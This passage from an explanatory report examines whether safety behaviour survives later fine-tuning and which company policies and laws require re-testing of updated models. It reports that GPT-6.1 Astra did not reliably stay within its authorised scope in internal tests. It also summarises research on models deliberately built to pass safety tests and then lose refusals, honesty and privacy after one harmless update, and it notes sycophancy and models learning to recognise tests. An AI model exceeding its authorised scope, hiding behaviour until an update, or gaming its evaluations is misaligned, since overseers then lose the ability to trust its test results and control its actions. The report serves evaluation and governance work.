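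Honesty and privacy failed in the same way. In the fragile Llama model built to become dishonest, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2% after the Alpaca step. The researchers tested privacy with facts about invented authors that the models were supposed to have forgotten. Both fragile models revealed none of these facts before the step and reached the maximum leakage score after it.

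The ordinary models were much more stable, but Mistral still lost 6.6 points on AdvBench after one training step on mathematics. With about 500 prompts, that is a larger drop than chance would usually produce.

Bakman and colleagues also report that larger models can hide more. Their evidence from language models is indirect, because they varied the size of a LoRA adapter on one Llama model instead of comparing models of different sizes. As they raised the adapter's rank from 2 to 16, the number of random sequences it could hide until an update grew roughly in proportion.

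The main limitation is that the researchers made these models fragile on purpose. They don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models, although they think milder forms of this fragility, such as failure after many harmless updates, may occur naturally. They also couldn't produce the effect at the smallest of the three step sizes they tried. The fragile language models, unlike those in the theorem, didn't match the ordinary ones on every input, so a broad enough test might have told them apart.

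### Trial updates

The safest response is to repeat the behavioural tests after every update, even one that uses harmless data and has an unrelated purpose. If a customer does the fine-tuning, either the customer has to test the result or the provider has to test it before making the model available.

A trial update can give some warning before release. The tester briefly trains a copy of the release candidate on the kind of data it is likely to meet next, runs the same safety tests on both versions, and compares the results prompt by prompt before discarding the copy. Developers of open models have the most to gain, because they can't re-test every version that other people make. The plain-language summary of *Hair-Trigger Alignment* calls for evaluation methods that explicitly test how well a model withstands future changes.

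The theorem doesn't rule out trial updates, because they directly measure behaviour after training. But each trial covers only the data and settings it used. A trial with Alpaca would have exposed both fragile models. In a trial with GSM8K, the fragile Llama model would have lost only 3.1 points on AdvBench. The fragile Mistral model would have lost 9.5 points, but the ordinary Mistral model lost 6.6, so a tester could easily have attributed the drop to normal variation.

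A useful trial should include data from the planned update, if it exists, and at least one set of general instructions. It should use the same optimiser and learning rate as the real update. Saving checkpoints during the trial helps because a decline may start slowly. It also helps to run the same trial on an older model that is known to have held up well, because it is otherwise hard to say whether a loss of five points is unusual.

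It is still uncertain whether trial updates predict anything about ordinary models. Bakman and colleagues show that a trial can expose a fault that researchers built in, provided the data is similar enough. Huang and colleagues show that further training can reveal differences between checkpoints with matching scores. Neither paper tests whether a short trial predicts the effect of a longer, real update. Testing this would require running trials on many ordinary checkpoints, giving each one its real update, and checking whether the checkpoints that became less safe in the trial also lost the most safety after the update.

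A failed trial is still worth acting on because it shows that at least one harmless update can break the model's safeguards. The developer can vary the safety data and try again, or warn the people who will fine-tune the model. A passed trial is weaker evidence, so the updated model still needs its own tests.

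## When company policies and laws require new tests

Company policies and laws each have their own triggers, the events after which a developer must test an updated model. To compare these triggers, suppose a developer makes a released model's answers warmer with a short round of DPO that uses little compute. The model's capabilities stay the same, but it now complies with more harmful requests.

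### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A new or updated deployment is covered if it could plausibly reach one of these levels and no existing report on safeguards deals with the resulting risk. The framework gives four examples:

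- a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only employees use it
- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable
- an incremental update or distilled model whose capabilities rise unexpectedly.

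OpenAI runs automated capability tests on a version of every covered model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available tools. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for expert studies. Before release, a model that reaches High capability also needs evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it.

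The DPO example probably would not fall under these rules, because the list includes incremental updates only when capabilities rise. Under a footnote, fine-tuned versions of a model below the High level ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

The footnote doesn't exempt fine-tuned versions of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cyber, though OpenAI could argue that its existing report on Astra's safeguards already covers the risk. But such a report can rely on refusals as a safeguard, so it may no longer match a model that refuses less. The framework leaves unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group. It also commits OpenAI to reviewing safeguards when there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but this depends on someone finding that evidence.

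The framework is also out of date. It states that OpenAI has no models at the Critical level and that the company expects to update the text before it has one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical but still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version.

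### Reviews between training and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage of use to the next, regardless of its capabilities. Researchers first train and test the model in isolated environments, then employees use it for ordinary work, and finally the public gets access.

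A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the tests at each move:

| Move | What OpenAI tests |
|---|---|
| From research to use by employees | Alignment and how easily monitors can follow the model, partly by replaying recorded coding sessions |
| From employees to the public | A wider set of alignment and safety tests; for frontier models, automated attacks as well; for the most capable, tests by outsiders |

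Before public release, OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised while employees were using the model, to see whether the underlying behaviour has changed. For Astra, OpenAI made the alignment evaluation before internal use blocking, so a bad result could prevent employees from using the model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and is still writing the framework for it.

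OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes two further checks. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks misalignment flags from step to step and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also keeps fixed sets of tests for known failures and compares results across models and deployments to find regressions. These comparisons might well catch the warmer model in the example, if they include refusals and OpenAI runs them on small updates.

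The stage reviews are less likely to catch it, because they apply when a model moves to wider use and this model has already been released to the public. It is unclear whether another round of DPO would trigger a new review.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In its November post, OpenAI cites the model as one it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

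GPT-6.1 Astra was due for testing under the Preparedness Framework anyway, because it was a frontier model meant for release. But the framework's thresholds concern capabilities, and it took a propensity evaluation to find the problem. OpenAI delayed a product because of the result.

OpenAI did release the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to the public. According to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. He describes the problem as partly mitigated. After an adjustment like this, the refusal and jailbreak tests need repeating.

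### Who checks OpenAI's results

Companies do most of the checking themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that senior staff in several existing teams now do this work, with biology and cyber assigned separately. Specialists may well run better tests in their own fields, but no single team has an overview of all the risks, and a change in refusals can affect every field at once.

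Outside evaluators are starting to get more access to AI companies' internal materials. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organizations can receive checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

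Transluce's work is the closest to alignment fine-tuning. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations. The review could reveal that the company's regression tests miss important behaviours, but it doesn't make Transluce responsible for approving each update.

Critics think the access is too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. An assessor who can't talk freely to the people who trained a model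 may never learn that a late training stage took place.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have numerical triggers for new tests. The first version, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The 2024 version kept the fourfold rule but replaced the three-month interval with a trigger based on six months' worth of these improvements.

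Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies on Risk Reports instead. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering the risks of its models and the measures against them. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must discuss how that model changes the analysis. The policy requires outside review only in some circumstances.

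The warmer model in the example isn't more capable, so it wouldn't need that extra discussion. The next Risk Report might cover the model, but that could be months after users got it. Anthropic's system cards show that the company often tests more than this minimum, including refusals and everyday conduct.

Google DeepMind has changed its policy in a similar way. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version called for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Later versions of the model needed another assessment only if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. In the 2026 framework, the company promises to look for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life. Neither the 2025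 nor the 2026 wording clearly covers a model that has only become more willing to use capabilities it already had.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

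Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't specify any event after which a provider must repeat the evaluation. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue after a round of DPO, though the round doesn't automatically require a new set of tests.

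The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the code. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to cover its legal duties in Europe and California, and uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold for serious harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, and includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

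Under this framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses of the model, and a serious incident. OpenAI assesses systemic risk again before updating the report.

This rule could cover the DPO example. If OpenAI had accepted a model's biological risks because the model reliably refused dangerous requests, weaker refusals would undermine that reasoning even if the model's capabilities hadn't changed. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. A condition such as "unsafe answers to biology requests rise above 1%" would make it clear when the duty applies, although the framework doesn't require a number.

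Under a second, less helpful rule, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exception fits the DPO example, so OpenAI could skip the update even though the model's refusals had become weaker.

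The framework also provides for lighter tests when OpenAI releases an updated model or suspects a material change in risk. Releasing the warmer model would meet the first condition, but OpenAI says only that it "may" run these tests from time to time, and it doesn't list the behaviours they cover.

The Commission's AI Office supervises providers in the EU and can request documents and evaluate models itself. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similarly safe to one that has already had a full assessment.

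### Changing another company's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model usually takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much computation the original took, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model with systemic risk.

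A rough calculation shows how little alignment training counts under this rule. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model forwards and four to work back through it. For an invented model with 200 billion weights and 100 trillion training tokens, that gives

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{14} = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

Suppose another company trains it with DPO on 300,000 pairs of answers, and each answer with its prompt has 1,000 tokens. That makes 600 million tokens. DPO also runs the frozen reference model forwards, which brings the cost to eight operations per weight for each token:

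$$8 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (6 \times 10^8) \approx 9.6 \times 10^{20}$$

The DPO run uses 0.0008% of the original computation. The limit is one third of the original computation, or $4 \times 10^{25}$, so the company could repeat the whole run more than 40,000 times before reaching it. Even if post-training took as large a share of computation as it did for OLMo 2, at most 0.52%, it would use about a sixty-fourth of the limit.

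Anthropic's old fourfold rule would not have caught such a change either. The model would need another $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations to trigger it, or 375,000 of these DPO runs, ignoring adjustments for better methods. Yet the earlier experiments on harmless fine-tuning show that a short run can weaken refusals. A company that does such a run on an open model stays well below the Act's limit and doesn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model, although other parts of the Act may apply to the product it builds.

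### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The invented model above would qualify. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

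SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer's safety framework. It doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, but the document does not define "substantially modified". Its section on updating reports applies to models under the EU Act, and its passage on lighter tests describes when OpenAI may check an updated model, but not when California would require a new report. OpenAI could treat the warmer model as a minor revision or a substantial one, and readers have no stated rule for judging that choice.

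California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also has a time-based trigger, under which large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. ITPro doesn't name the statute behind the suit, so we can't yet tell whether the case will test SB 53's wording.

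New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so it is similarly unclear whether a small update requires one. Developers have to read Illinois SB 315 separately because its trigger may differ from California's.

### Which triggers would catch the change

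| Trigger | Where it appears | Would it catch the DPO example? |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Early Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies, EU rule for modifiers | No |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic's Risk Reports, six-month check under the EU Code | Late, if at all |
| Gain in capability | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's framework | No |
| Weaker reasons for accepting the risk | EU Code | Yes, if those reasons include refusals and the developer notices |
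| Substantial modification | California, New York | Depends on the developer's definition |
| Move to a wider stage | OpenAI's reviews | Probably not, once the model is public |
| Each release | OpenAI's optional lighter tests | Yes, if they happen and include refusals |

The practical problem with triggers based on capability or on weaker reasons for accepting the risk is that the developer has to know something has changed before the rule requires new tests. If nobody measures refusals after the DPO round, the developer has no reasonable grounds to believe that they became weaker.

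Requiring tests at fixed intervals avoids that problem, but the tests can come too late. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, so a check every six months would most likely have missed the whole episode. Only a rule tied to each release would have required a test in time, and that test would have helped only if it covered sycophancy.

### Fixed triggers or judgement

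The main argument for a fixed trigger, such as "test refusals whenever the weights change", is that outsiders can check whether the developer followed it. A looser rule leaves room for dispute. When GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, safety experts claimed that the company had not applied the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI answered, according to Fortune (2026), that these were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. The framework partly supports both sides, because the line that lists the safeguards doesn't include this condition but the description of the risk beside it does.

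*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, makes a similar complaint about the safeguards sections, which don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. The review therefore concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. Judgement also comes under commercial pressure when a product is ready to launch, as the GPT-4o update was.

Fixed triggers are hardest to justify when they are based on compute. OpenAI points out that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A compute limit misses those improvements, as well as changes in what a model refuses. Any numerical limit also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, for example by splitting one large update into several small ones.

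A rule that covers every release avoids that loophole but can waste effort. If every change in tone required a laboratory study, developers would have a reason to delay useful repairs, including repairs to refusals. Fixed tests also become less informative over time, so a developer could follow the rule fully and learn very little. A model may learn to recognise the tests, and OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

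These objections apply much more to expensive tests than to cheap ones. Automated tests of refusals, jailbreaks and default behaviour cost little compared with a release, so a rule could require them whenever the weights of a public model change. It could leave long expert studies to judgement, much as the tester's own procedure does. The rule would also need to include tests with harmless requests and to apply when the system prompt or filters change.
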